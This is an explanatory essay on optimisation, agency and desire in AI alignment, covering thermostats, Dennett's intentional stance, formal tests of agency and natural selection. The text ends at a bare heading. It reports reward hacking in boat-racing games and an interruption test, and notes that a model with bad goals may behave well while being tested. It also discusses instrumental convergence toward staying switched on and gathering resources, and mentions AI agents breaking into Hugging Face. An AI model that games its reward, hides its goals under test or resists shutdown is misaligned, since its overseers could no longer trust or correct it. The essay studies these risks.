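# Does a goal-directed optimiser count as an agent? Optimisation, desire and AI alignment

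## What optimisation, agency and desire mean, and why alignment must tell them apart

Optimisation is a process that reliably moves a system towards a small set of outcomes from many different starting points. A chess program does this on a board, and a dog breeder does it over generations. Agency is the capacity to act. Desire is what people usually cite to explain why somebody acted, as in "she crossed the road because she wanted a coffee". In humans the three go together so regularly that we seldom need to separate them, but a machine can have some without the others. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, deals with programs that steer very effectively towards an outcome but, on most accounts, have no desires. Researchers disagree about which of these programs count as agents, and about whether the answer matters in practice.

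OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it repeats actions that earn reward more often, and the reward was the game's score. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The trained program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players without completing the course.

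OpenAI put the fault in the reward, and a better reward would presumably have produced better driving whether or not the program wanted points. But whether it wanted them affects what the boat would do if the course changed. Suppose somebody closes the lagoon. If training left the program with a fixed habit of turning near those three targets, the boat will go on turning in front of the barrier. If training left it with something like an aim of gaining points and a picture of the course, the boat will head for other targets. Nobody watching the original game could tell these two programs apart. "It wants points" may be loose shorthand for what the boat has done so far, or it may be a prediction about what the boat will do next, which could turn out wrong once the lagoon is closed.

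### Measuring optimisation

Optimisation at least has a measure that makes no mention of wanting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an early text by one of the founders of the alignment field, starts from two things: a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance of doing that well by luck. Optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-two logarithm of that fraction:

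optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

A panel of ten two-way switches has 1,024 possible settings. Suppose one of them is best. A process that reaches it has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits, because each bit halves the size of the target. A process that only gets into the best 128 settings has hit a target of 1 in 8, which is 3 bits.

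Measured optimisation power depends entirely on how the outcomes are ranked. If the outcomes of a CoastRunners game are ranked by points, the boat in the lagoon shows a good deal of optimisation power. If they are ranked only by whether the boat finished, it shows none, because every possible outcome is at least as good as not finishing, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Any string of thirty coin flips looks highly optimised to someone who decides afterwards that it was the target, so an observer needs some way of working out which ranking, if any, a system is steering by.

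Yudkowsky's answer is that we should explain a system by a goal only if stating the goal, and how strongly the system steers towards it, shortens the description of what the system does. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads". A goal is a more useful explanation when an observer cannot predict a system's intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result, even after disturbing the system. For example, an amateur playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky was clear that the criterion depends on the observer as much as the system, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human being's behaviour from their physical parts, without referring to goals.

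Readers of the post raised objections that still apply. One was that the measure ignores effort. A process that walks up the only hill in a landscape and a process that finds the highest of many hills can score the same number of bits, though the second task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the difficulty of any particular kind of search. Another reader pointed out that if every optimiser that could plausibly be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though luck would produce it only once in 1,024 tries.

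A further limit, which matters more for alignment, is that a high score shows that optimisation happened but not where. A Toyota Corolla, to take Yudkowsky's own example, is highly optimised, but its engineers did the optimising and the car does none. The CoastRunners program was certainly optimised during training, when the learning algorithm exerted optimisation pressure, a push towards whatever scored high. Its behaviour in the lagoon does not settle whether the finished program is itself an optimiser, in the sense that it does some optimising of its own while it plays.

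### Senses of "agent"

The least demanding definition of an agent in common use comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, which counts anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They admit that a pocket calculator meets this definition, since it "perceives" the keys for 2 + 2 and "acts" by displaying 4. But they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A definition that includes calculators is little help for alignment.

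In the narrower, thin sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour an observer predicts best by assuming it acts to reach a goal. This is close to Yudkowsky's test for when it is useful to describe something as having goals, and it applies regardless of how the thing works inside.

An intentional agent acts because of states that work as beliefs and desires. On the dominant account of such action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an event is an intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. An example of Donald Davidson's shows why the second condition is needed. A climber intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his grip on the rope, and the intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement he had in mind, but he did not let go on purpose. Applied to machines,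 the example implies that finding a desire-like state in a program (an internal state that plays the role of a desire in producing behaviour, felt or not) would not be enough to show that the program acted intentionally. One would also have to show that the state caused the behaviour in the right way.

Philosophers disagree about when anyone is justified in ascribing such states. Instrumentalists require only that the ascription predict behaviour well, which is the idea behind Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Realists also require internal states with the right content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kim Sterelny's argument that even where desires explain behaviour well, drives can sometimes explain it equally well. Drives are simpler mechanisms that need not represent anything.

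The most demanding sense of agency is autonomy, a word that engineers and philosophers use differently. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it perceives and learns rather than on what its designer built in. Their example of a creature with little autonomy is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes in to check it before pulling the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires, as when somebody wishes they did not want a cigarette. A coding program that works all night without supervision might be fairly autonomous in the engineer's sense and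 have no desires about its own desires.

How a system ranks as an agent depends on which conditions a definition includes, so these senses don't quite form a single ladder. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" that requires no mental states and that bacteria have. It does require a metabolism that keeps the organism going, so on their account artificial systems lack even minimal agency. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) takes from the same proposal the condition that goals guide behaviour, but leaves out metabolism. It uses four conditions (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and guidance by goals) and judges systems built on large models to be the most agentic so far. Dropping the metabolism condition therefore moves language models from below bacteria to the top of the ranking. Philosophers and AI researchers were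 still debating the minimal conditions in May 2026, at the symposium recorded in IVADO's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026).

### Six traits that come in degrees

Perhaps agency should be defined by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent.

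| Trait | What a system with a lot of it does | What having little of it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Represents itself as part of the world, and its behaviour as affecting that world | A detailed model of physics that leaves out the computer running it |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering program that only ever splits a question into smaller questions |
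| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Following a rule whatever comes of it |
| Scale | Responds to effects that are far away or far in the future | Responding only to the next few seconds of a game |
| Coherence | Works as a single unit towards the plan it judged best | A person who sets an early alarm and then switches it off |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | The wasp with her caterpillar |

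A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers round congestion, and most animals have several of the traits to some degree. Ngo did not think that intelligence automatically brings these traits. He could imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer but has none of the traits, because its training did not select for them. He also saw pressure towards developing them, because systems that strategise over long periods do better in complex environments and are more useful to whoever pays for them.

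Ngo presented the list as a starting point, and it has weaknesses. Words like "considers" and "judges" are psychological terms, so applying them to a neural network requires either a behavioural test or an examination of its internals. The list also leaves out desire. Consequentialism comes nearest, since it involves treating some outcomes as better than others, but philosophers could still disagree about whether a system that scored high on all six traits wants anything. The omission is useful here because we can ask how agentic a system is, case by case, without first having a theory of desire.

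### Where a goal comes from, and what it is for

A goal can be given, adopted or self-set. A given goal comes from outside, as when a dispatcher tells a courier to take a parcel to a certain address. In AI, the source may be a designer, a training signal or an instruction. An adopted goal is one taken up while working, as a means to the task. If the courier finds the bridge closed, for example, she adopts the goal of finding another way over the river. A system can also adopt a goal from another system, as the courier would if she stopped to help a colleague with his deliveries. A self-set goal is one that the courier generates and chooses herself, such as deciding, unprompted, to learn Italian.

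Goals can also be instrumental or final. Someone who saves money for a holiday pursues the money as an instrumental goal, a means to something else. Enjoying the holiday may be a final goal, pursued for its own sake. This distinction is separate from where a goal came from. If the courier cares about the parcel only because of her wages, the goal her dispatcher gave her is merely instrumental for her. An AI system may not have its designers' goal even as an instrumental one. Ngo distinguishes what designers select a system to do well from what the system itself aims at. Designers might build a program to amass power by playing the stock market, and it might trade very well with no goal of gaining power and no understanding of how its trades affect society.

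Experimenters can build instrumental goals into a task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language agent, a language model set up to act over many steps, in a small text maze. A locked door blocked the way to the goal square, so the agent first had to fetch a key from elsewhere in the maze. In every run it collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal, making nearly optimal moves throughout.

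### What the distinctions are for

The most immediate use of these distinctions is predicting what happens when something gets in a system's way. Russell and Norvig contrast two designs for an automated taxi. A reflex taxi follows a rule to brake when the car in front shows brake lights. A goal-based taxi works out that the car in front will slow down and that braking will avoid a collision. In ordinary traffic the two may behave identically. When it rains, the goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjust all the relevant behaviour, whereas somebody has to rewrite the reflex taxi's rules. The same flexibility is worrying in a program whose goal is wrong, because it lets the program find ways around measures meant to stop it.

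The distinctions also determine how far *instrumental convergence* applies. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that very different final goals make the same means useful, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. A system that makes paperclips and a system that proves theorems would both get less done if switched off. Ngo points out that this leads to danger only if the final goal is large enough in scale to benefit from such means, and the system identifies them and pursues them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Staying switched on would help the CoastRunners boat collect points, but nothing suggests that the program behind it represents an off switch or a world outside the game. On this argument, the thesis depends much more on planning, scale and self-awareness than on whether a system feels anything.

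Where to make a repair depends on whether the fault lies in the instruction, the training signal or the model itself. For CoastRunners, OpenAI blamed the training signal and suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many racing games so that the program would learn what races are normally for. In a recent counterpart, the fault is harder to locate. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a boat race in which arrow tiles mark out a circuit and yield reward. The prompt did not mention the objective, and a hidden score tracked how well the model did what the designers intended. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile, collected the reward and stepped back, even after its reasoning described the movement as oscillating. Its hidden score averaged about 13 out of a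 possible 45 or so.

To test whether the missing instruction was to blame, the researchers told a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. The related model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 with no task description at all, so the choice of model mattered more than the instruction. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

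The two boats look alike, and Çağatan and Zhao treat the second as a case of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward without doing what its designers meant. But the boats seem to differ in how well they pursued reward. OpenAI's boat earned more points in the lagoon than it could have earned by racing normally. GPT-5-mini's loop earned about 9 points of visible reward per run, while the model that drove laps earned 24, so looping was a poor way to get even the visible reward. By Yudkowsky's measure, OpenAI's boat steers strongly towards its score and GPT-5-mini's hardly does. Saying that both boats "wanted points" hides this difference, and could lead an engineer to fix the reward when the problem is that the model gets stuck.

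Finally, the distinctions affect whether we are justified in ascribing intentions to a system. This became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A much smaller case from Çağatan and Zhao shows how easily such ascriptions can go wrong. In a test of whether models resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the best possible hidden score because it walked straight onto the tile that shuts it down. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was willing to be shut down.

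### Two places to start

Some people think that only behaviour matters for safety. If a system reliably brings about an outcome across many situations and obstacles, then it wants that outcome in the behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about inner states. On this view, the system poses the same problem to everyone in its path whether or not it really has desires. Wissuchek and Zschech take a similar view for practical reasons. They say that debates about whether machines have mental states remain speculative, whereas agent-like behaviour can be observed. The advantage of this approach is that we can test it today and take precautions without waiting for a theory of mind.

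Others think that talk of goals without desires makes predictions misleading, even though its only purpose was to help with prediction. Ngo notes that practically any behaviour counts as maximising *some* utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), so saying only that a system has a goal rules out almost nothing. Dennett's approach works on familiar things because people already know roughly what goals to expect of them, but nobody knows this about a neural network with a trillion parameters. People rely instead on what they know about human wanting, which may not apply. Arghal and colleagues add that a system may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and that a system with bad goals may behave well during a test if good behaviour serves those goals.

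A behaviourist has a fair reply to part of this. Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal must shorten the description already excludes most of the silly utility functions, and the remedy for a misleading test is more tests in more varied conditions. The strength of this reply depends on how far evidence from situations people can test carries over to those they can't, which include some of the most dangerous, such as when a system has become able to prevent its own correction. Examining a system's internal activity may eventually help. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the maze and some upcoming moves from their agent's internal activity, though a map and a route are closer to belief and planning than to desire. Their maze also shows, on a harmless scale, how behaviour can mislead. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of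 runs, which nobody would have predicted from watching it fetch the key only as a means to open the door.

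## The thermostat: is correcting errors enough for agency?

A household thermostat is about the simplest machine that people describe as trying to do something. Suppose the owner sets it to 20°C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting. It turns the heating on when the room cools to 19°C and off when the room warms to 21°C. The gap between those temperatures stops the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. If somebody opens a window, the room cools faster and the heating runs for longer.

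Engineers call this negative feedback. The difference between the reading and the setting is the error, and the error triggers a change. The change reduces the error only if it is in the right direction. If an electrician wires the switch backwards, so that a cold room turns the heating off, the error grows.

### Purpose as error correction

The idea that a loop like this amounts to having a purpose comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and a goal.

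Scientists at the time distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided this problem by redefining teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the remaining error. A target-seeking torpedo turns because of the signal it is receiving from the ship now, so no future event has to cause the turn. They did not think every machine had a purpose. A clock, for example, runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed at a final state.

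Even on their account, behaviour can be purposeful without error correction. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from its eye to adjust the movement, yet they counted the strike as purposeful. They also distinguished feedback that predicts from feedback that doesn't. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. An ordinary thermostat's feedback is the amoeba's kind, since it responds to the current temperature without predicting later ones.

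The analysis had some explanatory power. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects back too far, and swings more and more widely until it misses its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum do the same when they lift a glass of water, and suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in deliberate movement. But they defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted this was vague. Their method also deliberately left out the object's internal organisation. At most, then, they gave an account of wanting in the behaviourist sense.

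### Does the thermostat believe the room is cold?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) and argued, partly as a provocation, that thermostats have beliefs. In his account, a thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

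McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to one simple thermostat was legitimate but hardly necessary, because anyone can understand the mechanism directly. It is a little more useful for thermostats in general, which measure temperature in different ways but share the same three "beliefs". It is most useful for systems whose workings are largely unknown. It can help even someone who has a program's complete listing, because they may be unable to observe the program's current state, or simulating it may take a billion times too long.

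Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought it absurd to credit thermostats with beliefs. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He openly asserted this without arguing for it. He did argue that the difference between the mental and the non-mental has to lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He thought we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change because tools are extensions of our own purposes.

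McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that light switches and telephones have beliefs too. In his example, an adult tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into "thinking" the room is too hot. McCarthy argued that the adult is using the child's concepts properly, and that the child can then predict what the furnace will do. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with zero or one members, but a number system that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

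The candle is a good example of a useful ascription, but it doesn't answer Searle's point. A description can be useful even if nothing in the thermostat corresponds to it. McCarthy was mostly discussing when people should use the word "belief", while Searle was discussing what a belief is.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett compared this with two other ways of predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to what a thing is made of. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his argument, gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed, as people do when they trust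 an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes how to use the *intentional stance*. The observer decides to treat the system as rational. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it could perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then she predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In this way, an owner can predict that her dog will run to the door when she picks up the lead, even though she knows nothing about its neurons.

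The intentional stance usually gives coarse predictions. We can't use it to predict exactly which trades a stockbroker will make today, but we may be able to predict which kinds she'll avoid. It works best when the mechanism is too complicated to follow and the system is good at getting what it needs. It works badly when the system breaks and no longer does what it rationally should, and we then have to go back to its design or its physics. Sometimes the stance adds nothing. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. We would correctly predict from this that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without the stance.

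A thermostat is only slightly better than a lectern in this respect. Dennett was willing to call it a believer, though about the least interesting one. He pointed out that very little ties its states to temperature in particular. If someone connected the same control mechanism to different equipment, the state that meant "too cold" might mean "too slow" or "too low". As the system gains more senses and more ways of acting, fewer situations fit all its internal states, until it becomes natural to say that the states represent one particular environment. On this view, belief comes in degrees, and a thermostat has hardly any.

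Dennett also denied that whether something has beliefs depends only on the observer. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones from the motions of particles, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. He says they would still not see why a broker's order has the same effect on the market whether it is placed by telephone, by hand signal or in writing, which are physically very different events.

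In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what he thinks the Martians miss. He had a program print grids of 900 dots, made of alternating black and white blocks, and corrupt them with different amounts of noise. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is only a little noise, sending "alternating blocks of ten" and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. At 50 percent noise, no description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has spotted it. On his view, beliefs and desires are real in the same way, because describing people in terms of them compresses an enormous amount of physical detail and still predicts what they do.

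This is a weaker kind of reality than Searle demanded. The critic Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if treating it as rational yields useful predictions. Bennett suggests a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different senses, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack. Only the goal unites them. A thermostat fails this condition because "the switch closes when the sensor is cold" covers everything it does.

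### A ball in a valley and a cap on a bottle

Perhaps it would be better to leave belief out and return to the physical idea of reaching a target despite disturbances, as Alex Flint did in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction), even when something disturbs it on the way.

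A heated house is an optimising system under Flint's definition. The basin is every temperature that the heating can cope with, the target is the narrow band around 20°C, and opening a window is a disturbance. But a ball in a valley also qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again if someone kicks it halfway up. It has no sensor or setting, and makes no comparison between them. Flint's definition therefore identifies optimisation but not agency, and he did not intend the two to coincide.

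Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) discusses another object that could be mistaken for an optimiser. If an optimiser were anything whose presence makes some outcome much more likely, a bottle cap would be one, because it keeps water in the bottle. Flint's definition handles this case better. Water in a capped bottle stays there even when the bottle is shaken, but there is no wide basin, because water poured onto the table won't move back towards the bottle, with or without a cap.

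Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Flint's definition doesn't settle which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its surroundings. Flint had suggested looking for a part that can redirect the whole system. For example, turning a thermostat's dial to 18°C brings the whole house to a new temperature, whereas redirecting the ball means digging another valley. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this test identifies the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome somehow.

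In *Machine wanting* (2013), Daniel McShea argues that all goal-directed systems share a nested structure, in which a small entity moves inside a larger field that steers it. Because the entity is partly independent of the field, it can stray and come back. He thinks human wanting probably works this way, with some kind of neural field steering the mechanism that generates behaviour. He takes wants to be physical things rather than propositions, so a machine that only did logic could never have any. He allows that a conventional computer might simulate the right structure, though he suspects new hardware would do it better. But a ball in a valley seems to have this structure too, with gravity as the field, and hardly anyone would say that it wants to reach the bottom, so wanting would have to involve something more.

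### If everything has a goal, the word is empty

The hardest problem for all these accounts is that goals are too easy to attribute. As Ngo noted, practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows why, using the example of a robot that only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises utility perfectly. We can construct a utility function for a rock in the same way.

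Shah had proposed a better criterion in an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible moves, and the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the program using the table loses to any competent player. Attributing a goal to a system should help us predict what it will do in new circumstances. The twitching robot's utility function doesn't, because it lets us predict only the twitches already on its list. Shah admitted that he had no theory to separate sensible goals from silly ones like "pick actions that start with the letter A".

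### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer one way to draw the line. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation states how the system responds to each input. An "agent" explanation states a goal and predicts that the system will mostly choose the best actions for reaching it. They begin with even odds and apply Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards whichever explanation made the observed behaviour more probable:

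P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Suppose an observer watches ten moves, each with a probability of 0.9 under the agent model and 0.5 under the device model. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, under the agent model and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, under the device model. If the observer started out 50 percent confident in each description, her confidence in the agent description should now be 0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.00098), or about 99.7 percent. If each move had a probability of 0.9 under both models, her confidence would have stayed at 50 percent however long she watched.

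Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only goals they allowed. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device explanation by over a hundred million to one. When it wandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps, though 36 would have been enough, the method still favoured the agent explanation by about 100,000 to one. A goal can therefore explain even clumsy behaviour. But the method has no category for "neither", so when the triangle moved at random and both explanations fitted badly, it still gave a 92 percent chance of a device.

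The twitching robot is less of a problem for this method. In the general version, each explanation starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. A "goal" that lists the robot's twitches takes about as many bits as a device description with the same list, so the goal explanation has no advantage. For the thermostat, the device description "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting", so Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. By this measure, there may be no good answer to whether a thermostat is an agent in the thin sense.

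Like Dennett's patterns, the result depends on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power can describe any agent as a device that contains a general program for pursuing goals, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations for computing time as well as length, which counts heavily against such a device description.

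### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

Kenton and colleagues object that the Bayesian test can't separate the explanations when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because there is nothing to compress. They also object that the test uses only what a system actually does, so it might count an accident as a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideally suited to stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

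They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, a mouse that has learned this will head left to end up on the right, but a toy mouse with a motor that always drives it right will still head right.

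The method can also separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. This is useful for alignment because it gives researchers a way to test what a system values. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar, less formal test when they removed the door from a maze and watched whether their language agent still fetched the key. But the mouse must be able to learn about each change, and a system that fails to adjust may not have found out.

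The causal test gives different results for a thermostat depending on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat alone, the thermostat switches the cooler on at 19°C, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat's rule never changes, so by this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so together they count as an agent.

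Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight and not a defect, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, since training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer adapts to such changes once training stops. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out a formal account that ignores how a machine came about. On this account, a machine is an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs used to solve a decision problem under uncertainty. This also has an odd consequence, since even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the world.

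Whether to draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include its designer probably depends on what one wants to predict. The designer doesn't help predict what an installed thermostat will do tonight if the heater fails, but anyone predicting how next year's thermostats will behave with a new kind of heater should consider the designer. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a developer will retrain the system after circumstances change or leave it running as it is.

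### The stuck valve

Flint's criteria of a wide basin and tolerance of disturbance don't cover cases where the usual route to the target is blocked. One reply in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* suggests a rough test that does. On this test, a system is more of an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target from any start and past any obstacle. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a kick, but it can't get past a fence in its way.

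McCarthy found an equivalent example for thermostats in his own house. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Both were working properly. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The family got round the problem by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled and then warming both floors together. As McCarthy noted, the heating system was physically capable of doing the same, but its feedback loop gave it only a target temperature and a signal to send when the reading was off. It had no model of the house in which a valve could be stuck, so it could not detect that its command had failed, and it had no way to look for a different sequence of commands.

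## Natural selection: an optimising process with no goal in mind

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, although it has no target like the temperature someone chooses for a thermostat. It needs only three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich take these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

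Suppose that 1 percent of the mice in a cold valley carry a variant for thicker fur, that carriers leave 5 percent more surviving offspring than other mice, and that offspring always take after their parents. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Since 1.05⁹⁴ is about 98, carriers and non-carriers are roughly equal in number after 94 generations, and after another 94 about 99 percent of the mice are carriers. A further variant can then arise in mice that already have thick fur, so improvements accumulate. Nothing in the process compares the mice with an ideal of a well-insulated mouse or looks ahead, so a variant that does harm now will tend to disappear even if it would have been a useful step towards something better.

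### When talk of goals explains something

Biologists often describe evolved behaviour as if the animal had reasons for it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist might say the bees want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks the bee doesn't really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. In this kind of explanation, "goal" means the behaviour's *function*, the advantage that made it spread.

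Okasha argues that biologists have reason to talk about goals as well as functions, because functions belong to single traits and goals belong to whole organisms. Treating an organism as an agent means assuming that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one end, its reproductive success. He calls this *unity of purpose*, and it sometimes fails. For example, a parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the top, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant does serves the ant would misunderstand the climb. Most organisms have enough unity for the assumption to work, and Okasha concludes that treating them as agents captures a real pattern.

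Selection itself is a much worse candidate for an agent. Okasha notes that Darwinism rules out the idea that evolution unfolds according to a plan. Another of his examples suggests that selection also lacks unity of purpose. Some male fruit flies carry a variant X chromosome that stops them producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. They have far fewer viable sperm as a result, but the variant spreads because it benefits the chromosome. Selection gave the fly both its courtship behaviour and a trait that undermines courtship, and the two serve no single end.

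People also see purposes in animal behaviour that has a simpler explanation. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the ground before setting off. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. Okasha thinks explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would make it harder to understand.

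A test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson helps separate the cases. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike that food. If the rat keeps pressing, it was acting from habit, but if it stops, the pressing depended on whether it still wanted the food. Dickinson also required the animal to learn which action causes which reward. Okasha considers this too strict, since an animal could act on a desire without being able to work out new means to an end.

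### Selection and control

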